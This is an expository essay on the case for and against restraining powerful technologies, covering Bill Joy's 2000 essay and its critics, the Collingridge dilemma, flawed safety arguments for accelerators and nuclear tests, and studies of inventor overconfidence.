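# Human limits, overconfident innovators and the case for restraint on powerful inventions

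## The case for restraint and the case against it

Technological restraint is any deliberate decision to stop, delay or limit the development of a technology that someone could pursue. Parents make a similar choice on a small scale when they let a new driver take the car out only in daylight. Societies face such choices over weapons, crops, medicines and machines, and people disagree about whether to restrain an invention before it has hurt anyone. Supporters argue that people foresee the effects of their inventions badly, that inventors trust their own judgement too much, and that a few technologies are so dangerous that one such mistake could leave no chance to correct it. Opponents reply that no such limit would hold, or that it would do more harm than the invention.

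### Joy's essay

In April 2000 the American magazine *Wired* published a famous case for restraint, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building devices out of individual atoms and molecules) and robotics could end the human species. Joy was an unlikely person to make this argument, having worked on the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and on the Java programming language. Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, noted in a reply that Joy had also co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee. The reporter John Markoff (2000) described him as departing from the usual optimism of his industry.

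Joy thought self-replication set the three technologies apart. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ or a microscopic machine could copy itself, and the copies could do the same, until nobody could stop them. He feared a designed plague, a "gray goo" of tiny machines consuming the biosphere, and a species of intelligent robots that would displace humanity. He also argued that the new technologies would be easier to obtain than nuclear weapons, which had required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time. They would need neither large facilities nor scarce supplies, so a small group, or one person, might do what only states could do before. Companies were also developing them for profit, so the work was not confined to a few government laboratories that could be monitored.

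The history of the atomic bomb influenced Joy most. The physicists at Los Alamos began work because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, but they carried on after Germany's defeat. Joy attributed this mainly to momentum, as the first test was close. By his account, they went ahead with that test even though an early calculation by Edward Teller had suggested the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and a revised one still put the odds at three in a million. (Teller said that he later ruled the possibility out entirely.) A plan to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency reached the United Nations in 1946 and failed, and by 1949 the Soviet Union had exploded its own bomb. Joy concluded that scientists have to take responsibility early, because projects gain momentum and the time for agreement is short.

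Joy considered other ways to escape the danger and rejected them. Colonising space would leave most people behind. A defensive shield against runaway replicators, acting as an immune system for the biosphere, might attack the biosphere itself. That left relinquishment, which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Relinquishment is the strongest form of restraint and means giving up a line of research or a technology altogether. For example, a motorcyclist who sells his bike and intends never to ride again has relinquished riding. Joy was asking for more than a moratorium, which is a temporary halt that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met, as when a town closes its beach until the water tests clean.

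His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions, which an international convention followed in 1972. He admitted that genetics and robotics would be harder to restrain, because everyone would want their products, whereas biological weapons had few buyers. Enforcement would therefore require inspection on an unprecedented scale, in cyberspace as well as in laboratories, with a real loss of privacy and commercial secrecy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

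It is hard to tell how much he wanted to give up. He wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies, and he thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care, so he can't have meant an end to all genetic engineering. But he never specifies in the essay which work should stop and which could continue, and his critics read him as condemning whole fields.

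### The argument in steps

Joy did not set out his reasoning formally, but the essay contains an argument that one could make about any sufficiently powerful technology:

1. Foresight is limited. People cannot reliably tell beforehand what a powerful invention will do.
2. Innovators are overconfident. The people who decide whether to go on trust their own foresight more than their record justifies.
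3. Some errors are irreversible. With certain technologies, one wrong decision can cause a harm that nobody can put right.
4. Therefore society must limit the development of those technologies in advance, without waiting for the harm to appear.

Limited foresight justifies restraint only if the dangerous effects stay hidden until it is too late to act on them. If forecasts are just often wrong, a developer can move in small steps and learn from what goes wrong. Joy says dangerous effects could stay hidden that long because the systems involved have many interacting parts, so a change cascades through them. For example, heavy use of antibiotics produced resistant bacteria, and spraying with DDT produced resistant mosquitoes.

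The ignorance also cannot be total, because then nobody could say which technologies to limit. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos made this point in a reply quoted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. He wrote that people cannot settle even with hindsight whether cars have been good for society, yet Joy wanted them to decide in advance which inventions to forgo. Joy's best defence is probably that recognising a danger takes less foresight than managing it. People can know that a thing copies itself without knowing where the copies will end up. But this defence works only for technologies with a warning sign as plain as self-replication.

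Overconfidence is more trust in one's own judgement, ability or prospects than the results justify. An amateur who allows a weekend to tile a bathroom, after his last two took a month each, is overconfident. The premise has to establish that innovators underrate dangers more often than they overrate them, since otherwise there would be less reason to take the decision out of their hands. It also has to establish that whoever sets the limits judges better, or at least errs on the safer side, since officials and campaigners can be overconfident too. Joy's evidence here is thin. He remarked that his own career in software suggested that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities", and he quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson on the "technical arrogance" that nuclear weapons inspire in scientists. Testimony from two insiders doesn't show how common or how large the fault is.

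The premise about irreversible error is the reason the conclusion includes the words "in advance". An irreversible catastrophe is a harm so large that nobody can correct the error afterwards, with human extinction as the extreme case. On a smaller scale, a mushroom picker who eats a death cap by mistake may not live to apply the lesson. When people can repair their mistakes, they can allow new inventions, watch the results and regulate later, and poor foresight is an ordinary drawback of progress. Anyone defending the premise therefore has to show that a given technology could do irreversible harm, with a probability high enough to act on. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Neither figure is a measurement. Defenders of the premise also have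 to account for the irreversible harm that going without a technology can do, for example to patients who die before a cure arrives.

Someone could grant all of this and still reject the conclusion, because it also assumes that the limits would reduce the danger and that their drawbacks would be smaller than the danger they remove. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2005), in *Future technologies, dystopic futures and the precautionary principle*, doubts the inference for another reason, which concerns the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against a possible serious harm before there is proof of it. He argues that versions strong enough to justify such restrictions lead to contradictory recommendations, and that weaker versions do not seem to justify them.

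### The replies of 2000

People began arguing about the essay at once. That April, Joy, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose predictions had helped to alarm Joy, took part in a Stanford conference on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity, according to The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* The written replies dispute different parts of Joy's argument.

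Max More, a philosopher who later framed a "proactionary" principle to protect the freedom to innovate, answered in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The institute was a transhumanist organisation, which hoped to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. More called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He thought it unworkable because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised medicine, wealth and military strength. The world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect, so he saw no hope of stopping every company, government and hidden group from working on things much easier to hide. Worse, only the careful would comply, leaving the reckless to continue the work. He wanted open societies to speed up instead, so they would have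 defences ready when someone else's machines or germs got loose.

More's moral objection starts with a comparison to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because it requires little and may win eternal life. He granted that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it greatly cut the risk of extinction with little sacrifice. But he denied that the sacrifice was small, because billions of people suffered from diseases that the relinquished technologies might cure. He also described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that people tolerate only because they are used to it. Even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, he wrote, it would not necessarily be right. He valued the free search for knowledge and the transcending of human limits above mere survival, so evidence about risk could not settle this part of the dispute.

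Kurzweil's views were much closer to Joy's than either man's reputation suggested. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared the fear of self-replicating technologies and said he often defended Joy against critics who thought such technologies impossible. They differed over how broadly to relinquish technology, which Kurzweil called the granularity of relinquishment. He argued that giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was hopeless, because nanotechnology results from thousands of separate projects in every industry that keep making things smaller. A ban, in his view, would push the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. But he accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up particular dangerous designs. For example, the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had proposed a guideline that researchers build no physical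 device able to replicate in the natural environment. Another safeguard would make every replicator get its instructions from a secure central server, so that it could not copy itself unsupervised.

This middle position is attractive, but it is weakest in biology, where the danger was nearest. Kurzweil said that the central-server design is impossible in the biological world, and that routine biology laboratories would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He took reassurance from computer viruses. By his estimate, the damage they do is worth much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computing, because defences had evolved along with them. He thought that people would respond even more strongly to lethal replicators. They might, but computer defences improved through a long run of infections that their victims survived, and Joy's premise about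 irreversible error is that there may be no such run.

Five years later, the two men agreed on a case. *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005) objected to the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome after scientists had reconstructed the virus. It called for international agreements to limit such publications, in a passage reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil & Joy protest risky (natural) nanomachine recipe publication*. It also called for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses. The limits on publication reflect Joy's side of the earlier dispute, and the work on defences reflects Kurzweil's.

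John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the Berkeley researcher Paul Duguid disputed Joy's forecast. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) argued that he looked at technology alone and left out the people around it. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had predicted a nuclear plant in every home and pessimists a nuclear apocalypse. Instead, protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties drastically slowed the industry. Genetically modified crops had looked just as unstoppable until consumers boycotted them and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. A warning like Joy's could even help prevent what it predicted by prompting people to act.

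Brown and Duguid's longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), added figures. As late as 1974, experts predicted some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but about 100 were running when it ended. Thomas Malthus's reasoning implied that population would grow 256-fold by 2000, but it grew about sixfold. Brown and Duguid also thought exaggerated fear was itself dangerous, because Malthus's arithmetic had lent support to the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century and overestimates of new threats might make civil liberties look like a luxury.

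The examples are good, but they support Joy more than Brown and Duguid seem to notice. Treaties, regulation and boycotts are forms of restraint, or produce it. If they stopped the nuclear-powered household, then restraint can work, contrary to More's claim. But some of that resistance came from people living near Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, after the accidents there. Reacting well to accidents does not show that a society can prevent one it would not survive.

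Neither side's technical forecasts have proved especially accurate. Joy thought that assemblers, machines that build products molecule by molecule, were quite likely within twenty years, but none had been built by the end of 2020. Brown and Duguid called worries about robotics premature and thought computer science was about as far as ever from the language skills of a five-year-old, yet computers were conversing fluently within twenty-five years.

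### Whether restraint holds, and what it costs

The replies mix two separate objections. One is that restraint cannot hold, because somebody will always go ahead. The other is that restraint does too much harm, because people lose cures, wealth or freedom by it. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the researcher Matthijs Maas takes up Joy's question again for advanced artificial intelligence and draws a similar distinction. He separates whether restraint, by which he means withholding a technology indefinitely, would be desirable from whether it would be viable.

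A little notation helps. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if development runs freely, *q* the chance under restraint, *L* the loss in a catastrophe and *C* the value of everything people forgo. On a simple reckoning, restraint is worthwhile when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

The objection that restraint cannot hold concerns *p* − *q*. If rivals carry on regardless, *q* is about as large as *p* and the left side falls to about zero. More thinks *q* would be larger than *p*, because the reckless would pull ahead. The objection about cost concerns *C*, which neither determines *p* − *q* nor is determined by it. Maas describes how mechanised sawmills went undeveloped in England for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. That limit held even though no such law existed, and the country went without the machines. An agreement not to publish a virus genome is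 closer to the reverse case, because most people would never notice the sacrifice but a single publication would permanently defeat the agreement.

The formula may also explain why More argued on both fronts. If *L* is the end of humanity, even a slight reduction in risk can outweigh a very large *C*, so an opponent who talks only about lost benefits will have trouble winning. But the two objections conflict when taken to extremes, because a ban that everyone ignores deprives nobody of a cure. A ban can both sacrifice large benefits and fail to prevent the danger only if some countries comply and others don't. Those that comply then lose the treatments but still face the danger from those that don't.

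More had that case in mind when he equated unilateral relinquishment with unilateral disarmament. Joy's favourite example, the United States giving up biological weapons, was also unilateral, but he thought it made the country safer because others could easily have copied whatever it developed. The two men disagree about whether having a dangerous technology protects its owner from other people who have it. More thought that it did, and that only the most advanced knowledge could supply a defence, while Joy thought the defences would be about as dangerous as the threats. Joy still held this view in a later talk, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk*, where he said that more technology cannot solve a problem with the management of technology.

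## How far the effects of an invention can be foreseen

Someone who says that nobody can foresee the effects of an invention may be talking about risk, uncertainty or ignorance. A woman who buys a raffle ticket faces risk, because she knows the possible outcomes and can work out the odds. A couple who open a restaurant face uncertainty, because they know it may fail but can't work out the odds from statistics. Ignorance means not knowing all the possible outcomes. A family might check a house for damp, dry rot and subsidence before buying it, but never consider that a neighbour might practise the drums at night.

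A new technology usually brings all three. A company testing a drug may have good data on how often it causes headaches, only a guess at the chance of liver damage, and no idea that it will harm the children of women who took it. An insurer can price the risk of headaches and doctors can watch for liver damage, but nobody can prepare specifically for a harm that nobody has thought of.

Joy's fear of changes cascading through complicated systems was mostly a fear of what people do not know. The physicist Percy Bridgman had a similar fear in March 1946, shortly before the United States exploded an atomic bomb under water. He wondered whether the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the sea. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he argued that even the best minds cannot imagine what may happen far outside anything people have tried. His argument is hard to answer because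 experts who rule out every danger they have thought of have not shown that there are no others. But it would have applied equally well to the first railway and to many other things that turned out fine.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge (1980) described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people don't know its effects well enough to say what to change. By the time the effects are plain, companies have built factories and customers depend on the product, so any change is slow and expensive. A couple planning a kitchen face the same problem on a smaller scale. They can easily move a wall while the plan is on paper, but they find out that the room is too dark only after it is built.

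The American engineer Thomas Midgley is responsible for two of the best-known examples. In 1921 he found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment and wastes power. Cars burned leaded petrol for decades, and the lead from their exhausts damaged children's brains. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

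In 1928, Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for use in refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. The ozone layer shields living things from ultraviolet light. By then people all over the world had CFCs in their refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans.

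People foresaw the danger of leaded petrol, though they were uncertain what dose would cause harm, so it is a poor example of limited foresight. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison, and several workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924. At a conference called by the American Surgeon General in 1925, some public-health experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison people in the street. The industry answered that nobody had proved harm at such low doses, and sales resumed.

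The damage CFCs did to the ozone layer was hard to foresee, because nobody in 1930 had any reason to ask about ozone. The refrigerants of the time included ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and leaks could kill. Thomas Midgley showed that CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. A careful inspector would have tested for those two dangers and approved the new refrigerant.

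Collingridge's dilemma is also less strict than it sounds. Knowledge of a technology's effects and dependence on it both grow gradually, so there may be a period when people know enough to act and can still do so without great difficulty. CFCs had such a period. Governments agreed to phase them out in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that would stay easy to correct, not to stop inventing. That approach reserves restraint for technologies that nobody can build that way. A machine that copies itself in the wild would be an extreme case, because its makers could not recall it.

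### When the safety argument may be wrong

Experts sometimes calculate the chance of a catastrophe before anyone goes ahead, and they often get a reassuringly tiny number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how much reassurance such a number should give. They pointed out that it holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the safety argument is sound, and read the upright bar as "given that". Then

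P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A safety report supplies only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is right. Suppose that this is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. Then

P(*X*) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

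That is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so it would hardly change if the experts lowered their estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Such a figure can only mean that a disaster is impossible if the physicists have understood the matter correctly.

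Ord and colleagues defended one in 1,000 as a modest guess at how often arguments fail. They cited an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, give the wrong dose of a drug about one or two times in a hundred. Neither figure comes from safety reports on physics experiments, which get more checking than most papers, and Ord and colleagues accepted that the hard sciences may do better. But lowering the chance of a flaw from one in 1,000 to one in a billion would take a millionfold improvement.

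"Probing the Improbable" divides flaws in scientific arguments into mistakes of calculation, modelling and theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones, and a colleague checking the sums could have caught that. Checking the sums would not have caught Lord Kelvin's mistake. He calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, which was far too young, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was warming it from within.

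The formula can be applied to a real safety report on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator on Long Island. Some people feared that it might make a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. One influential analysis of this kind put the chance of disaster below two in a billion per year. But the analysis had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculated that an error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 percent chance that it contained a flaw.

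In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument that it was safe. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original limit.

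A flaw in a safety argument does not prove that the invention is dangerous. The formula depends heavily on P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admitted that people have very little idea what value to give it. They have to fall back on what they would have believed without the argument. If that is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total in the worked example falls to about two in a billion, and the report was nearly right. The formula does show that a tiny calculated risk is not enough to settle the question, and that somebody also has to consider how likely a catastrophe would seem without the calculation.

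Ord and colleagues agreed that a flaw in an argument could generally also mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Since any argument may be flawed, they proposed using several independent ones. Mangano and his colleague Steven Giddings did this in their safety paper for the Large Hadron Collider, giving two arguments that would both have to fail for there to be any danger. The first was that any black holes the collider made would evaporate almost at once. The second was that, even if they did not, black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see.

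### Two forecasts by weapon scientists

During the war, Teller worried that the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to ignite the surrounding air and spread the fire through the atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the idea to Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division. Bethe later said that he had not believed it "from the first minute", as the science writer Philip Ball recounts in the magazine Nautilus.

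Teller then worked through the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in Los Alamos report LA-602. A fire can spread through the air only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses. Hot air loses energy fast because its electrons give off radiation, and the surrounding air is too transparent to trap it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. Even when they assumed that the nuclei would react almost every time they met, they found that the heated air would lose more energy than it produced.

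LA-602 is less confident than this makes it sound. The margin of safety shrank as the temperature rose, which the report treats as disquieting, although reaching the worst temperatures would have taken far larger bombs than anyone was planning. It ends by mentioning the remote possibility of "some other less simple mode of burning" and asking for more work, because its argument was complicated and had little experiment behind it. The report was finished in August 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded, so it can't have reassured anyone in 1945, though the wartime reasoning was probably similar.

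They were right, and by a wide margin. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, confirmed that no bomb could ignite the air or the sea. Even an ocean with twenty times its actual deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily, would need a bomb of 20 million megatons to set it off. (A megaton is the force of a million tons of TNT.)

Joy's figure of three in a million also looks doubtful. Ball traces it to an article that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote for a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. Buck presented it as the limit above which the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the project. Bethe denied that there had ever been such odds, saying, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

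American scientists badly underestimated the power of the Castle Bravo test. On 1 March 1954, they exploded a hydrogen bomb with a new kind of fuel at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They had predicted 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. A later test in the series, Castle Romeo, also exceeded its forecast, producing 11 megatons, three times the predicted yield, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the accelerator dispute.

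Ord and colleagues used Bravo as a dramatic example of a faulty model, but their explanation of the fault is false, according to *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024). They gave the standard explanation, that the designers had left out the reactions of lithium-7, the more common form of lithium, which made up more than half of the lithium in the bomb. Bates and Chadwick, both Los Alamos scientists, describe recent calculations with modern computer codes in which lithium-7 added little to the explosion. A colleague at Livermore independently got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and think the real reason for the model's failure may never be fully understood.

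The lithium explanation was easy to believe because, within months of the test, scientists had more than sextupled their estimate of how much fusion fuel lithium-7 produces. They had found a large mistake, but not the one that mattered. This casts doubt on the hope that developers can move in small steps and learn from what goes wrong, because Bravo's designers had strong reasons to learn, yet their successors repeated the wrong lesson for about seventy years.

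The two forecasts differed mostly in what they were meant to establish. LA-602 only had to show that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere, so it could assume the more dangerous value for every uncertain quantity. The prediction for Bravo was a best estimate of the yield, so an error in either direction would make it wrong. Scientists can be fairly confident of an upper limit even when they can't predict the exact result.

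The Bravo scientists also got a good estimate when they asked for an upper limit on the size of the explosion. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (2013), an official American history, describes a message of 18 February 1954 in which the designers gave an upper limit for safety planning. It was about as large as the explosion that followed. William Ogle, who commanded the scientists at the site, had already ordered aircraft to keep a distance suited to a limit above 15 megatons. His caution may have saved lives.

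But planning for a larger explosion, which the planners had done to protect their own people, did not prevent fallout from harming the islanders. According to the history, fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the predicted yield, because the size of the cloud does not depend strongly on the size of the bomb. The bomb also stood on a reef, so the cloud carried coarse debris that fell quickly. The winds at important heights were about ten degrees off the forecast in the wrong direction, which was within the normal error of a weather forecast.

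There were some signs beforehand that the Bravo forecast was unreliable. The fuel was new, the calculations were crude and Ogle plainly did not rely on the best guess. But LA-602 also had warning signs, including an unmeasured reaction rate and its three authors' wish for more research. An outsider would have had trouble ranking the two forecasts by how confident the scientists sounded. It would have been more useful to ask whether they had chosen assumptions that overstated the danger, how much safety margin remained after that, and whether anyone had checked the work independently.

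Even those tests come from comparing two cases after the results were known, and the comparison is not quite fair, because nobody would have survived to record the error if LA-602 had been wrong. A long record of correct forecasts that the world will not end is therefore weaker evidence of skill than a long record of correct weather forecasts.

### Whether ignorance counts against bans too

The best reply to the premise is that a ban also relies on a forecast, as Dertouzos argued with his remark about cars. In the same column, MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he called it "arrogant" to think that human logic can anticipate the effects of what people do. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the price of a two-million-dollar processor among many users, and the American defence research agency built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid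 buying a computer for every contractor. Both succeeded because they let people share information, which neither was built to do. Radar, built for war, became essential to air travel. Dertouzos wrote that the early assessments of thousands of innovations had nothing to do with how they turned out.

This objection is strong because people fail to foresee benefits as well as harms. Anyone who had stopped the Arpanet in 1970 would have given up the web without knowing it. A defender of restraint who adds up the benefits a ban would sacrifice will therefore always miss some, possibly including the most valuable.

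The defender can reply that Dertouzos chose inventions whose surprises were mostly pleasant, and that a list of Midgley's inventions would have included more harmful ones. Dertouzos also exaggerated how badly the early assessments did. Radar detected aircraft and the atomic bomb destroyed cities, as their designers expected, though the assessments missed other uses. Someone who wants to stop a weapon may need to foresee only what its makers are trying to build.

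Dertouzos also made forecasts. He saw no sign that research would soon produce the technologies needed to make computers intelligent, a view that has held up no better than Brown and Duguid's. He wanted people to go on inventing but to be "ready to stop, when danger is imminent". That policy assumes that they will recognise the danger in time and still be able to stop, and Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to doubt both assumptions.

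So neither side can avoid forecasting. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on the risks of artificial intelligence, illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. But when a decision is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options, and people have to compare it with the others using whatever rough probabilities they can get. Going ahead with an invention also relies on a forecast of what it will do. A later section discusses whether irreversible harm should get extra weight when comparing the options.

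A defender of restraint can't appeal to ignorance alone. If the bare possibility of an unimagined catastrophe were enough to justify a ban, it would justify a ban on everything. Ord and colleagues considered this objection with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, or that holding on to it won't, and with no plausible mechanism the two possibilities cancel out. The defender therefore needs some reason to think that going ahead is more dangerous than holding back. Self-replication is one such reason, because a virus that spreads between people could plausibly kill a great many of them, even if nobody can give the odds.

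A person with a reason like that is no longer purely ignorant. She has identified a possible catastrophe but is uncertain how likely it is, which gives her a much stronger case for restraint. But such restraint protects people only from dangers that somebody has already thought of. A cautious official in 1930 who knew that leaking refrigerators could kill would have had good reason to ban ammonia and sulphur dioxide and require CFCs instead, because nobody yet knew that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

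## Whether innovators are overconfident

People who know how little they can foresee may still act sensibly by leaving a margin for surprises. The argument for restraint therefore needs its second premise, that innovators trust their own foresight more than their record justifies. Psychologists and economists have tested this on inventors, company founders and executives, but nearly all of them asked about money rather than danger, which is what the premise concerns.

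### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* distinguished three mistakes that researchers had often treated as one. Overestimation is rating one's own performance, past or future, too highly. A student who gets three questions right in a ten-question quiz but believes she got five has overestimated her score. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against other people. The student overplaces herself if she thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her.

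Overprecision is being too certain that a belief is correct. Suppose 100 students each say they are at least 90 percent sure they scored below five. If they judge their own certainty well, no more than about ten should be wrong. If 20 of them scored above five, the students were overprecise. Someone can be overprecise without being optimistic. A builder who swears that a job will take exactly 30 days and finishes in 20 underestimated his speed, but he was still too sure of his estimate.

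Overestimation and overplacement usually appear on opposite kinds of task. On hard tasks people overestimate their own results but rank themselves below others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, students gave themselves on average a 6 percent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz about the native plants of the Amazon. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know little about how well they have done and even less about how well others have done, so they lean on what they expected beforehand. Let *m* be the score a student expected before the quiz and *y* her impression of the score afterwards. Her estimate is then

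*w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *y*,

where *w*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to her earlier expectation.

Suppose she expected everyone to score 5, but the quiz was hard and everyone scored 2. She has a fairly good impression of her own score, so she gives her expectation a weight of only 0.2 and estimates 2.6. She knows less about her classmates, so for them she gives it a weight of 0.5 and estimates 3.5. She has overestimated her own score and still ranked herself below people who did no better. If the quiz was easy and everyone scored 9, the same weights give 8.2 for her and 7 for the others, so she underestimates her score and overplaces herself. Her errors in both cases come from reasoning sensibly with poor information, not from vanity.

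Inventing something is usually hard, so on this theory inventors should overestimate their chances but need not think themselves better than their rivals. Overprecision is more persistent than the other two, and Moore and Healy found little evidence of its opposite. When researchers ask people for a range they are 90 percent sure contains a number, such as the length of the Nile, the range contains it less than half the time. Overprecision may be the worst of the three mistakes when an invention is dangerous, because an engineer who is wrongly certain that an accident cannot happen has no reason to prepare for one.

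### Inventors and the advice to stop

An advisory service at the Canadian Industrial Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, gave researchers a good way to compare inventors' hopes with an outsider's judgement. It assessed ideas for a fee, mostly from people inventing outside companies and universities. Cummer (1998), who ran the service, described it in *Commercializing Inventions*. Its analysts considered 37 factors, such as market demand and ease of production, and graded each idea from A to E. A D meant that they did not recommend further development, and an E meant that they strongly advised the inventor to stop. Three-quarters of the ideas got a D or an E.

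The grades predicted sales fairly well. In 1996 researchers at the University of Waterloo telephoned 1,095 past clients and asked whether they had ever sold their invention. Six of the 24 who had received an A had sold theirs, compared with 27 of the 657 with a D and 3 of the 163 with an E. Cummer concluded that people who ignored the advice to stop should clearly have followed it.

The inventors' record was a little better than he allowed. About half of those who got a D or an E did stop, and an abandoned idea cannot sell. If all 30 successes came from the 400 or so who carried on, their success rate was between 7 and 8 percent, about twice as high as it first appears. That is still low, and it counts inventions that sold, whether or not they made money. *The Return to Independent Invention*, a study of 1,091 inventions, reports that 60 percent of marketed inventions lost money.

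To find out why people carried on after being advised to quit, Astebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, surveyed inventors about what they did next. They found that 29 percent kept spending money and 51 percent kept spending time. According to Åstebro, Herz and colleagues (2014), in *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship*, the survey covered 820 inventors, and their further efforts produced little or nothing of value. Marsden (2016), in *Ideas Aren't Everything*, puts the number of inventors at 780.

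The researchers compared the inventors with a random sample of 300 Canadians. They measured overconfidence by asking people to estimate how well they had scored on a general-knowledge test. They also measured optimism, a general belief that good things will happen. Someone who plans a picnic without checking the forecast because he expects good weather is optimistic, but he isn't overrating his own ability. The inventors were more overconfident and more optimistic than the general population.

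Optimism helped to explain why the inventors carried on, but overconfidence had no effect. After being advised to stop, optimists spent 166 percent more than pessimists. Money already spent also had an effect, and an inventor who had put in $10,000 typically put in another $10,000. People make the same mistake when they sit through a bad film because they have paid for the ticket.

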